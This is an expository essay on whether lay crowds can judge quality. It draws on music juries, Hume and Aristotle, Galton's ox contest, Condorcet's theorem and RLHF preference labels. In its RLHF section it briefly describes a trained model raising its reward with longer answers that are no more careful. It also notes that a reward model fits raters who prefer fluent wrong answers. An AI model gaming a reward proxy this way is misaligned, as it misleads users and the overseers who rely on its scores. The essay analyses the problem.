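# Whether lay crowds can judge expert quality, and how reliable crowd preference labels are

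## What it means for a crowd to judge quality

A lay crowd is a large group of people who have no training in the thing they judge, and whose verdicts are combined into one. Examples include concert audiences voting for a prize and readers rating novels. Critics and philosophers have long argued about whether such verdicts reflect the quality of the work or only its popularity. The question now matters commercially too, because companies that train AI language models pay people to compare pairs of answers and use their choices to steer what the models write. If those people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, the training passes their mistakes on to the models.

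Music competitions allow a fairly clean comparison of expert and lay judgement. At some international competitions, a jury ranks the finalists and the audience votes for its favourite among them. *Do Experts and Laypersons Differ?* (Asmat, Borowiecki and Law, 2023) reports that the audience votes while the jury deliberates, that both have heard the same playing in the same hall, and that in principle neither knows the other's choice. The jury usually has 7 to 13 members, mostly well-known performers and teachers. They are experts, meaning people with recognised training or a record of practice in the thing they judge. The audience includes agents and concert organisers as well as fans and local volunteers, but most of it has no such training. At the 2022 Van Cliburn piano competition, the jury's first prize was worth $100,000 and the audience prize $2,500.

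Suppose the two prizes go to different pianists. Who was right, and by what standard?

### Expert judgment, results and enjoyment

Checking a judgment of quality requires a criterion to compare it with, and people who argue about quality often have different criteria in mind without noticing.

If quality means what trained judges would say, the jury is right almost by definition, although one jury is only a small sample of trained judges and another might have chosen someone else. Parncutt (2018), in *The reliability/validity of cognitive/emotional approaches to the evaluation of musical performance*, lists criteria that judges might use, such as fidelity to the score, the composer's apparent intentions, a surprising personal interpretation, or the excitement of the audience. He expects experts always to disagree about how to weigh these. He also writes that scientists tend to assume a competition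 has a best player whom the judges must find, while many humanities scholars would say that "best" only means the player the judges consider best. If the humanities scholars are right, the jury cannot be mistaken, and an audience that disagrees with it has not made an error either.

Quality can also be judged by an outcome measure, a result that does not depend on the rater's opinion, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. For pianists the closest equivalent is later success, and Asmat and colleagues use wins in future competitions. This measure is imperfect because juries decide those competitions too, so it still depends on expert judgment. Asmat and colleagues acknowledge that while Martha Argerich and Maurizio Pollini are clearly better pianists than three economists, which of the two is better is a matter of taste. There may well be a fact about who is better when the difference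 in quality is large but none when it is small, as it is among the finalists of a major competition.

When quality means what people enjoy, a crowd has an advantage because its members are reporting their own preferences. If 60% of all concertgoers would prefer pianist A, the figure will be between about 57% and 63% in 95% of random samples of 1,000 concertgoers, and larger samples will be more precise. The sample must come from the people whose enjoyment is in question, since season-ticket holders' preferences are poor evidence of what teenagers like.

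More votes measure a crowd's liking more precisely, but that precision doesn't carry over to expert judgment or to results. Suppose listeners enjoy large gestures at the keyboard, and trained judges give no credit for them. A thousand votes will measure the enjoyment of gestures very precisely, and a million even more so. The crowd's liking measures expert judgment or results only to the extent that it correlates with them, and the number of voters doesn't affect that correlation.

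Food researchers build the distinction into their methods. Ares and Varela, in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, describe the traditional rule: trained assessors do analytical tests (how strong is the bitterness?), and ordinary consumers do hedonic tests (how much do you like it?). Researchers widely agree that trained assessors should not do hedonic tests, because training teaches them to set their own preferences aside and a small panel cannot stand in for a market. There is much more disagreement about whether consumers should be kept out of analytical tests. Ares and Varela think untrained people can do a good deal of this work if researchers adapt the method, for instance by asking them to sort or rank samples instead of scoring each one on a scale. A lay crowd may therefore be able to report more than its own pleasure, but that depends largely on the question, and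 "which do you prefer?" is a question about pleasure.

### Agreement is not correctness

When researchers have no criterion, they often check whether the judges agree. This tests reliability, which is how far repeated or parallel judgments of the same item agree. Validity is how far a judgment measures what it is supposed to measure. Parncutt applies both ideas to music competitions. A perfectly reliable competition would pick the same winner if the same musicians entered again in another year or city, and a valid one would pick its winner for musical ability rather than looks or a late place in the running order.

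Raters can be perfectly reliable and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose ten history questions each come with one true answer and one false answer, and the false answer is longer in seven of the ten pairs. Three raters who know no history choose the longer answer every time. They agree on all ten pairs and would make the same choices next week, so their reliability is perfect, but they are right on only three pairs, which is worse than tossing a coin. Adding a thousand raters with the same habit would leave the majority verdict at three out of ten. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't reduce a shared bias, which is an error that most judges make in the same direction.

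Low reliability is still a warning, because a rater who reverses half of their choices on a second viewing cannot have been right both times. But Parncutt describes a trade-off in which pursuing agreement can reduce validity. If jurors have to mark intonation, rhythm, tempo and so on separately, and organisers then add up the marks, the jurors will tend to agree more. However, experts dispute which items belong on such a list, and a list drawn up beforehand may leave out what is new in an exceptional performance. Parncutt would rather give up some reliability to keep validity. That seems reasonable for a jury of experts, but it isn't a general rule, since a juror who marks at random is unreliable and gains no validity from it.

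The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of items on which two raters agree. This overstates things, because two people who choose at random between two answers will agree about half the time. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes the chance agreement out:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers and agree on 70, and would agree on 50 by chance alone. Then κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, which means the raters reached 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

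Kappa depends heavily on the chance figure, which is 50 here because each rater picks the left-hand answer half the time (0.5 × 0.5 for both picking left, plus the same for both picking right). If both raters picked the left-hand answer 80% of the time, chance would produce 68 agreements (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), and the same 70 agreements would give a kappa of only about 0.06. Kappa cannot correct for a shared bias such as a preference for longer answers. Any two of the three history raters have a kappa of 1, provided the longer answer is not always on the same side of the screen.

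### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. Somebody has to write the rule that sets the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot. It traces the modern alternative to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring the goal from people's comparisons between behaviours, an idea that led to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

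Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues for having people compare language models' answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Concertgoers who cannot play the piano rely on the same difference when they judge a pianist.

A rater reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. In his lectures, Lambert uses the example of a prompt that asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. The group of people from whom a company draws its raters is the annotator pool. Some companies also ask how strongly the rater prefers the winner, but only the choice itself is usually used in training. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, since the rater only has to prefer one to the other.

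Next, the choices have to become scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each item one score, r, and ties the scores to the chance of winning a comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, the rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. As Lambert notes, only the gap matters, so scores of 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as scores of 1 and 0.

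In practice, people use the formula to infer the gap in scores from raters' choices. If 73 out of 100 raters choose poem A over poem B, the best-fitting gap is about 1. If poem B beats poem C by the same margin, the formula puts A ahead of C by 2 and predicts that 88% of raters would choose A, although nobody has compared the two. This prediction relies on the strong assumption that one number per item is enough. Raters as a group might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case no set of scores fits. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on the subject lists what the one number has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the rater's culture and the design of the screen.

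Companies cannot collect votes on every answer a model will write, so they train a reward model to predict the votes. This is typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs a score for a prompt and an answer. For each labelled pair, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 point lower. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty, which pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. The reward model can then score answers that no rater has seen.

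In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. (Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the labels directly.)

Neither the formula nor the penalty contains a term for truth or craft. If 73% of the annotator pool prefers a fluent wrong answer to a dull right one, a reward model that scores the wrong answer 1 point higher fits its data perfectly.

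### Why audiences and preference labels raise the same question

For both audience prizes and preference labels, people compare items, many of them without special training. Someone then adds up their choices and treats the total as a measure of quality. That last step is doubtful because an item can be more popular without being better. In both cases, researchers can check the total against expert judgment, such as that of a jury or a doctor reading medical answers, or against an outcome, such as a contestant's later career or whether a program passes its tests.

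Where a correct answer exists, as in mathematics, developers can often train on correctness directly. Lambert describes preferences as the tool for questions with no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Developers therefore rely on preference labels most where a criterion is hardest to find, which is also the music jury's situation. Labels on factual answers are different because a right answer exists, whether or not the rater looked it up.

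A label is evidence of different things depending on the raters' role, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may stand in for the system's designers, applying the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what their community likes. Or they may have a say because they represent the public, whether or not the question has a correct answer. Coyne argues that agreement between raters is a sensible check when they stand in for the designers or report on facts, but not when they report on a community's taste. For example, if a concert audience splits 55 to 45 between two pianists, two listeners picked at random would agree barely more than half the time and kappa would be close to zero, but the vote would still be a good measure of what that audience enjoyed.

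Many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. Coyne cites OpenAI's 2022 guidance to raters for an early RLHF model, which asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A rater could take that as a question about company policy, the facts, or their own sense of the words, and the label would not show which reading they used.

A crowd's verdict is evidence of more than the crowd's own enjoyment only if several conditions hold. There must be some quality that the judges can be right or wrong about. The judges must detect it better than chance, their errors must not share a bias, and they must judge independently. The verdict must also stay accurate once someone uses it as a target.

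That last demand is much harder for preference labels to meet than for audience prizes. Pianists may learn over a career what pleases an audience, but a prize goes to a performance that is already over, whereas RLHF uses raters' choices to train a model that produces new answers. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a general danger with such rewards, that some behaviours earn reward because they usually accompany success, though they have no value in themselves. If raters liked long answers because long answers were often the careful ones, a model can raise its score with longer answers that are no more careful.

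## Philosophical arguments for and against the untrained judge

Plato and Aristotle took opposite sides on whether audiences should judge music. They had real audiences in mind, because Athenian poets competed for prizes at public festivals. Later writers still argue over the two philosophers' premises.

### Plato on pleasure as the measure

In Plato's *Laws*, an unnamed Athenian explains how audiences took over the judging of music. In the old days, he claims, music came in fixed kinds, such as hymns to the gods and laments, and nobody was free to mix them. Educated officials judged the performances, and the boys and the rest of the crowd were kept quiet with a stick. Then some gifted poets who did not understand the rules began to mix the kinds. They also taught that music cannot be correct or incorrect, and that the listener's pleasure is its only measure. Audiences believed them and started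 to shout their verdicts, until Athens had what Plato calls a theatrocracy, or rule by the theatre audience. The Athenian blames this for a wider contempt for authority.

The argument is that music can be correct or incorrect, and that to tell which, a judge must know what kind of piece it is and what it is meant to represent. Most of the audience lacks this knowledge and goes by its own pleasure, so the audience's verdict does not measure quality, however many people share it.

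Earlier in the dialogue, Plato's Athenian accepts pleasure as the criterion for music, provided it is the pleasure of good and well-educated people. He also complains that the custom in Sicily and Italy of letting spectators choose the winner by a show of hands led poets to write to suit the spectators' poor taste. This worry is separate from the spectators' incompetence, since their votes can change what poets write next.

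The claim that music can be incorrect is the weakest premise, at least in Plato's version. His rules were conventions of Greek worship and festivals, and few listeners today think a composer makes a mistake by mixing a hymn with a lament. Anyone who drops those rules needs another account of what the educated judge knows.

The claim that untrained people go by their own pleasure is easier to test. In *Is this a "Fettecke" or just a "greasy corner"?*, Haertel and Carbon (2014) showed 17 students with no art training photographs of 213 puzzling objects, of which 134 were contemporary artworks and 79 were ordinary objects that looked much like them. The students rated each object on several scales, including liking and artistic quality. The artworks scored higher on both, but the gap was 1.67 standard deviations for quality and only 0.43 for liking. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal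 width, a randomly chosen artwork would beat a randomly chosen ordinary object about 88% of the time on quality and 62% of the time on liking. So these students could separate quality from their own pleasure when asked. But they may have been recognizing what museum pieces look like rather than detecting merit, because Haertel and Carbon counted an object as art if a prestigious museum had exhibited it or a renowned artist had made it.

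Haertel and Carbon then gave 80 of the pictures to 20 art students. The art students' ratings of quality correlated more strongly with their liking (0.68) than the untrained students' ratings had (0.51). The comparison is rough because the two groups saw different numbers of pictures, but it fits Plato's concession that an educated person's pleasure has some value as a measure.

### Aristotle's two arguments for the many

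Aristotle discusses music in *Politics* while considering how much power ordinary citizens should have. He gives two arguments for trusting non-experts, which readers often treat as one.

Aristotle argues that the many judge music and poetry better than a single man does. Each person has some good sense, and different people understand different parts of a work, so together they understand all of it. He compares their combined judgment to a feast to which many people contribute, which is better than a dinner that one person pays for.

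The argument that an untrained crowd can judge well depends on its members noticing different things, and noticing them accurately. Suppose three people watch a tragedy. One follows the plot closely, one has an ear for verse, and one has nursed a dying parent and knows whether the grief is believable. Together they can judge much of the play. If all three look only at the costumes, they can judge only the costumes, and ten thousand more spectators who do the same will add nothing.

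The argument also depends on some way of combining what each spectator notices. Aristotle says the crowd becomes like one man with many feet, hands and senses, but he doesn't explain how. If the spectators only vote for the best play, the one who heard the clumsy verse can be outvoted by two who didn't. Mathematicians have since worked out when a vote alone is enough.

Aristotle himself doubts that the claim holds for every group of people, and says that for some groups one might as well make it about animals. Later in the same work, he recommends that children learn to play music so that they can judge it when they are older. Citizens who grew up that way would have some training, so they would not strictly be a lay crowd.

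His other argument is that using a thing qualifies a person to judge it. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a helmsman judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. This argument doesn't depend on the number of judges, since one guest who has eaten the meal is enough.

According to the argument from use, a user judges a thing better than its expert maker does. This is a strong claim, but it covers only the qualities a user can notice. A guest knows whether the pork tasted good but may not know until the next day whether it was safe. A homeowner learns of faulty foundations when a wall cracks. Some users are also experts themselves. The helmsman, for example, is skilled in steering, though not in carpentry.

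Listeners are the users of a concert, so the argument from use supports a piano competition's audience prize, but only as a record of enjoyment. By pooling what they know, listeners might also be able to tell whether the pianist was faithful to the score, if enough of them know different parts of it.

Aristotle also considers the objection that only a doctor can judge a doctor. He replies that people who have studied medicine without practising it can judge too. This reply suggests that a music critic who can't play the piano can judge a pianist, but it doesn't show that a listener who has never studied music can.

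### Hume's true judge

The best-known defence of expert taste is Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. Hume thinks nobody believes that all tastes are equally right when two works differ greatly in quality. He compares ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton to claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. The view that all tastes are equally right rests on the idea that a feeling doesn't describe anything outside itself and so cannot be mistaken, but Hume thinks this view seems plausible only when the works are nearly equal.

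He also thinks it just as obvious that the essayist Joseph Addison is a far better writer than John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*. Few critics would now find a preference for Bunyan absurd, so even a difference in quality that looks enormous to educated people can merely reflect fashion.

Hume accepts that beauty is a feeling and not a property of the object. But he thinks some properties of objects naturally produce that feeling in people whose faculties are in good order, much as healthy eyes in daylight see an object's true colour. Most people's faculties fall short in some way. A true judge, according to Hume, has five marks:

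- strong sense, to understand how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose;
- delicacy, to notice small ingredients in a mixture;
- practice in the particular art, including more than one encounter with the work itself;
- comparison, meaning acquaintance with better and worse works of the same kind;
- freedom from prejudice, including friendship or enmity towards the author.

The standard of taste is the joint verdict of people who have all five.

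Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask and call it good, except that one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them, but when the cask is emptied, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume adds that the kinsmen would have been just as right if nobody had emptied the cask, though it would have been harder to prove.

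Both tasters would have lost a vote, and they disagreed with each other. Yet each had detected half of what was in the cask, which is the situation Aristotle describes. Writing down what each taster noticed would have revealed more than counting votes.

The key proves that there was leather and iron in the wine, but not that they made the wine worse. Food researchers would call the first an analytical question and the second a hedonic one. Hume's equivalent of the key in criticism is a set of general principles, which people form by observing what has pleased readers in many ages and countries. A good critic can point out a principle that a bad critic already accepts in other works, then show him that it applies to the work in dispute.

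Hume also appeals to the test of time. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleases them in Paris and London. This is an argument for trusting a crowd, provided it is spread over centuries. Ancient Athenians and eighteenth-century Londoners had different prejudices, which should tend to cancel out. Hume writes that a nation may be wrong about its favourite philosopher but is never wrong for long about its favourite epic poet.

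However, he also says that many people notice little on their own but enjoy a fine passage once someone points it out, and that every convert wins over others. If Homer's reputation reached London this way, his admirers there did not judge him independently of earlier admirers. The test also doesn't help with new works.

Scholars still disagree about what Hume's standard of taste is. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, finds hints of at least four possible standards in Hume's essay: rules, the decision of judges, an ideal spectator, and the test of time.

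Hume thinks some differences in taste are blameless and that no standard can settle them. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and some people prefer comedy to tragedy.

### The circularity objection

Hume's account seems circular. On his account, a good work is one that true judges admire, so we have to find the true judges before we can tell which works are good. But if we find them by checking that they admire good works, we already need to know which works are good.

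Hume anticipates the problem and replies that whether somebody is a true judge is a question of fact, not of taste. This is convincing for some of his marks of a true judge. Anyone can find out how many piano recitals a juror has attended, or whether one of the finalists is her pupil, without knowing which finalist is best. An experimenter could test delicacy by adding a trace of iron to some glasses of wine and seeing who notices.

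But Hume says the best way to establish delicacy is to use models that many nations and ages have admired, so identifying good judges again depends on identifying good works. Even if we could identify everyone who has all five marks, we would also need a reason to think that the marks lead to correct verdicts, since a person might have sharp senses and long practice and still admire the wrong things.

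The test of time can break the circle. We could start from works that have lasted, find the people who appreciate them best, and then ask those people about new works. But this makes the long-run public the final authority, and the critics' role is to predict its judgment. It also assumes that works last because they are good.

### Taste as a mark of social rank

Hume supposes that a crude painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with the highest admiration. Practice and comparison took books, travel and free time, which few people had in 1757, but he doesn't dwell on this.

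The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu developed this kind of observation into a theory in *Distinction* (1979). Using surveys of French people from the 1960s, he showed that taste in music and painting varied with schooling and class background. He argued that educated people treat the taste they learned from their families and schools as a natural gift, and use it to recognise one another and to keep others in a lower social position. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) describe a broader scepticism among scholars outside philosophy, who hold that social processes mostly determine which works enter the canon, the works a culture esteems most.

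Bourdieu's evidence weakens the argument that experts can be trusted because they agree. If ten jurors went to the same few conservatoires, their agreement may come from a shared bias, and their ten verdicts are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

Expert taste can reflect social rank and still detect real differences. Children from richer families may be more likely to learn to read music, but those who learn can hear wrong notes that others miss. The theory also doesn't favour the lay crowd, whose tastes have a social origin too. A better test of expert taste is to hide the names and prices and check whether experts still make the same choices, which wine judges, for example, often fail to do.

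### Does familiarity explain what people like?

Psychologists have found that people tend to like a thing more after encountering it several times, even if they don't remember encountering it. This mere exposure effect offers a simple alternative to the test of time, which assumes that art stays popular because it is good. Famous paintings may instead stay popular because museums and publishers keep showing them.

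The psychologist Cutting (2003) tested this with Impressionist pictures. He took 66 works that had belonged to the painter and collector Gustave Caillebotte and matched each with another by the same artist, similar in date, style and subject. He and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries for reproductions of all 132 works and found 4,232 reproductions in 980 books. He used the counts to estimate how often people had come across each picture.

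Cutting showed the pairs to 166 students, who marked the picture they liked better. They chose the more frequently published picture 59% of the time, although they said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures. Students who had taken an art history course had the same preference as students who hadn't.

Combining the votes strengthened the 59% preference for the more published picture, which won the group's vote in 48 of 64 pairs, or 75%. If familiarity caused the preference, combining the votes amplified a shared bias.

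The counts alone cannot show that familiarity was the cause, because publishers might choose to print the better pictures. Cutting therefore showed the pairs to 63 children aged six to nine, who had seen much less art. They picked the more published picture 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. He also ran an experiment in a perception course, where he showed pictures at the start of 21 classes for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, students saw the less published picture of each pair four times and the more published one once. At the end, 116 students chose between the pictures in 51 pairs. They picked the more published one 48% of the time, compared with 57% in the original group for the same pairs.

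Cutting rejects the suggestion, made by some of his colleagues, that viewers could simply see which picture was better: "I don't believe this for a moment." His classroom result is good evidence that exposure can shift preferences by several percentage points, although he compared his students with a class from two years before and did not assign people to groups at random. It is weaker evidence that quality plays no part, since, as he concedes, quality could affect preferences alongside exposure. The children's result counts against any quality that is obvious to everyone, but Hume would expect children to do badly because they lack practice and comparison. Most importantly, Cutting compared Monets with similar Monets. Even Hume thinks tastes may reasonably differ when works are nearly equal, so the result is little evidence about how people would choose between a Monet and a hack's painting.

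Meskin and colleagues tested whether repeated exposure makes people like paintings that critics consider bad. They compared work by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter whose work one reviewer called a kitsch crime against aesthetics, with work by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian. According to the University of Leeds press release *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, more than 100 students saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times, and there was a control group. The students liked the Kinkades less after seeing them repeatedly, so exposure does not always increase liking.

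The press release quotes one of the researchers as saying that people liked the Millais paintings more, but Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in their blog post on the experiment, *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*, claim only that liking for them did not fall. If liking stayed the same, the experiment did not reproduce the exposure effect even for good art.

The Kinkade result fits Hume's remark that florid and superficial beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. However, the result comes from comparing only two painters, who differ in much besides quality, including period and style. On his website, Meskin writes only that exposure to bad art "may" decrease liking for it.

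The blog post also contains a small example of the circle in Hume's account. The researchers considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan, whose work critics had described as deliberately bad, in a follow-up experiment. After a while they began to like his paintings, so they dropped him, reasoning that bad paintings should have become less likeable. If researchers exclude every bad painting that people come to like, their experiment cannot detect such paintings.

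The philosopher Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, objects to both sides. Nanay points out that these experiments measure quick reactions, whereas the philosopher Richard Wollheim spent an average of two hours in front of a painting before judging it. Nanay admits, however, that the critic Clement Greenberg was known for judging in a split second. Nanay's main objection is that seeing one Sisley many times may change how much people like it, but this doesn't show how they will judge other paintings. To draw conclusions about taste in general, researchers would have to show people many early Impressionist paintings and then test them on others they had never seen. Nanay knew of no experiment on art that had done this.

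Nanay suggests a real-life case. Many influential film critics saw a lot of Antonioni and Bergman while training in the 1960s, and they now admire Béla Tarr and Abbas Kiarostami, whose films use the same kinds of composition. If that early viewing shaped their taste, as Nanay suggests, then the practice Hume requires of a true judge also gives critics of the same generation a shared bias.

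## When combining many judgments beats an expert

The standard example of an accurate crowd comes from a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and butchering, with prizes for the best guesses. Francis Galton, an English statistician, borrowed the entry cards and found 787 legible guesses. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reports that the median (middle) guess was 1,207 lb. The actual weight was 1,198 lb, so the median was off by less than 1%. Galton thought the result showed that democratic judgment was more trustworthy than might have been expected.

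Galton's figures contain small copying errors. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found that the median guess was 1,208 lb and the true weight was 1,197 lb, so the median was off by 11 lb. The mean guess was 1,197 lb, the same as the true weight.

Galton still preferred the median, because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. Pearson (1924), in *Statistical Investigations*, quotes Galton's complaint that an average gives power to "cranks" in proportion to their crankiness. If one competitor had written 10,000 lb instead of 1,200 lb, the mean would have risen by 11 lb and the median would hardly have moved.

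Half of the competitors missed by at least 35 lb, so the crowd easily beat a competitor picked at random. Wallis found that one person guessed the exact weight, 1,197 lb, so the crowd did not beat everyone, but nobody could have identified that person beforehand. An expert whom people can identify in advance is harder for a crowd to beat.

It's also unclear whether this was a lay crowd. In *The Ballot-Box* (1907), an exchange of letters in *Nature*, F. H. Perry-Coste of Cornwall suspected that most entrants in such competitions were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle. He mentioned a local butcher's son, not yet thirteen, who was already one of the best weight-judges in the district. Many entrants also competed often and learned from their mistakes. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were wild, but he admitted he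 had no facts to test this. He suggested that future cards ask for the entrant's occupation.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Galton's competitors wrote down numbers, whereas concert audiences usually just vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more accurate than a single voter. His result, the jury theorem, rests on these assumptions:

- there are two options, and one of them is correct;
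- every voter has the same probability, p, of choosing the correct one;
- the voters are independent, so that learning that one voter is wrong tells you nothing about whether another is.

With an odd number of voters, n, the probability that the majority is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 101 such voters, this rises to about 98%. An expert who is right 90% of the time would do worse than that, and about 40 of these voters would match the expert.

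If each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 less than 0.1% of the time. Adding voters makes a crowd more accurate when each voter is right more than half the time, and less accurate when each is right less than half the time.

The theorem doesn't require Aristotle's spectators to explain what they noticed, or even to notice different things, as long as their mistakes are independent. But it is easy to misapply, because p is the voters' accuracy on each question, and a good average over many questions is not enough. If 80% of people know the right answer to six out of ten questions, and only 30% know it for the other four, the average person gets six right. A very large crowd does no better by voting, because it gets the six easy questions right and the four hard ones wrong.

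Cutting's experiment with Impressionist pictures shows the same pattern, although his pairs had no correct answer. The more published picture won the vote in 75% of pairs. It would have won in about 99% if the 166 students had chosen independently, each with the overall 59% chance of picking it in every pair. It won less often because students tended to favor the same picture within a pair, and their preference for the more published one varied from pair to pair.

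### Correlated errors and shared bias

For numerical judgments, a formula shows how much averaging helps when judges make some of the same mistakes. If n judges each estimate a quantity, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

In this formula, b is the shared bias, σ² is the variance of one judge's error around that bias, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The second term is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n² because averaging divides the judges' sum by n and so divides its variance by n².

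The second term shrinks to σ²/n when ρ is 0, so a large crowd nearly eliminates it, but it never falls below ρσ² when ρ is above 0. The crowd is then equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. With ρ = 0.1, 1,000 judges are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, and so are a million. Adding judges does not change the shared bias, b.

Suppose a pianist deserves 70 points out of 100. Listeners overrate her by 5 points on average because they enjoy her gestures, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. The table gives the square root of the expected squared error, which is roughly the size of a typical error.

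| Number of listeners | Typical miss if ρ = 0 | Typical miss if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 points | 20.6 points |
| 10 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 8.1 |

An expert who is typically off by 7 points would beat any number of these listeners if ρ were 0.1, but would lose to a hundred of them if ρ were 0.

For a single pianist, a shared bias and a correlated error look the same, since both push most listeners in one direction. Over many pianists, the liking for gestures always raises the scores of those who make them, whereas other shared errors vary from one performance to the next. A noisy air conditioner might spoil one pianist's quiet passages for the whole hall, and a rumour that another pianist was ill might win him sympathy. These varying errors tend to cancel over many concerts, but adding more listeners at one concert doesn't make them cancel.

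Experts have correlated errors too. If the errors of ten similarly trained jurors have a correlation of 0.3, the jury provides about as much information as 2.7 independent jurors. Voters who see one another's choices may also share more errors, although *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* describes a debate about whether such influence helps or harms accuracy.

The ox competition seems to have been close to the ideal case. Wallis quotes a standard deviation of about 62 lb for the guesses. With no shared bias and no correlation, the mean of 787 guesses would typically miss by about 2 lb, so an exact hit took only a little luck. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the typical miss to about 20 lb. One competition can't rule out such a correlation, but the conditions were favourable because the entrants wrote their guesses on separate cards, wanted the prize, and had no reason to hope that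 the ox was heavy.

### What diversity guarantees

The American social scientist Scott Page popularised an identity about averages in his book *The Difference* (2007), and people often cite it as proof that diverse groups make better judgments:

(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − average guess)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the guesses, which is their average squared distance from the crowd's average. If the truth is 50 and two people guess 40 and 70, their average is 55 and the crowd's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. Each guess is 15 away from the crowd's average, so the diversity is 225, and 250 − 225 = 25.

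Because diversity cannot be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. This holds for any set of guesses, even those of a badly biased crowd, and the guesses don't have to be independent. In Galton's competition, the mean was exactly right, so the average squared error and the diversity were equal, at about 3,800.

Under the identity, adding diversity reduces the crowd's squared error only if diversity rises by more than the average individual error. If the person who guessed 70 guesses 90 instead, diversity rises from 225 to 625, but the average individual error rises from 250 to 850, so the crowd's squared error rises from 25 to 225.

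The identity also doesn't guarantee that the crowd will beat its best member. In the altered example, the person who guessed 40 has a squared error of 100, less than half the crowd's. Anyone who could identify that person in advance would do better using that guess alone than averaging it with the other.

It also applies to averages, not to majority votes. A majority vote can be much less accurate than a typical voter, as with the 101 voters who are each right 45% of the time but whose majority is right 16% of the time.

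### The surprisingly popular answer

When most people share a mistake, a better way of counting can sometimes recover the right answer from those who know it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The procedure is:

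1. Each respondent answers yes or no.
2. Each respondent also predicts what percentage of the others will answer yes.
3. The researchers average the predictions and compare them with the actual vote.
4. They select the answer that received more votes than predicted.

Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania answer yes, probably because they know that it is a large and historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who answer no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect to be outnumbered because they can see why others would choose Philadelphia. The average prediction for yes is therefore so high that the actual vote falls short of it, and the procedure selects no. When the researchers asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, yes received more votes than predicted, so the procedure kept the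 majority's correct answer.

The simpler remedy of giving more weight to confident voters did not work for the Philadelphia question, because people on both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence levels cannot always identify the right answer, even if every voter reasons perfectly.

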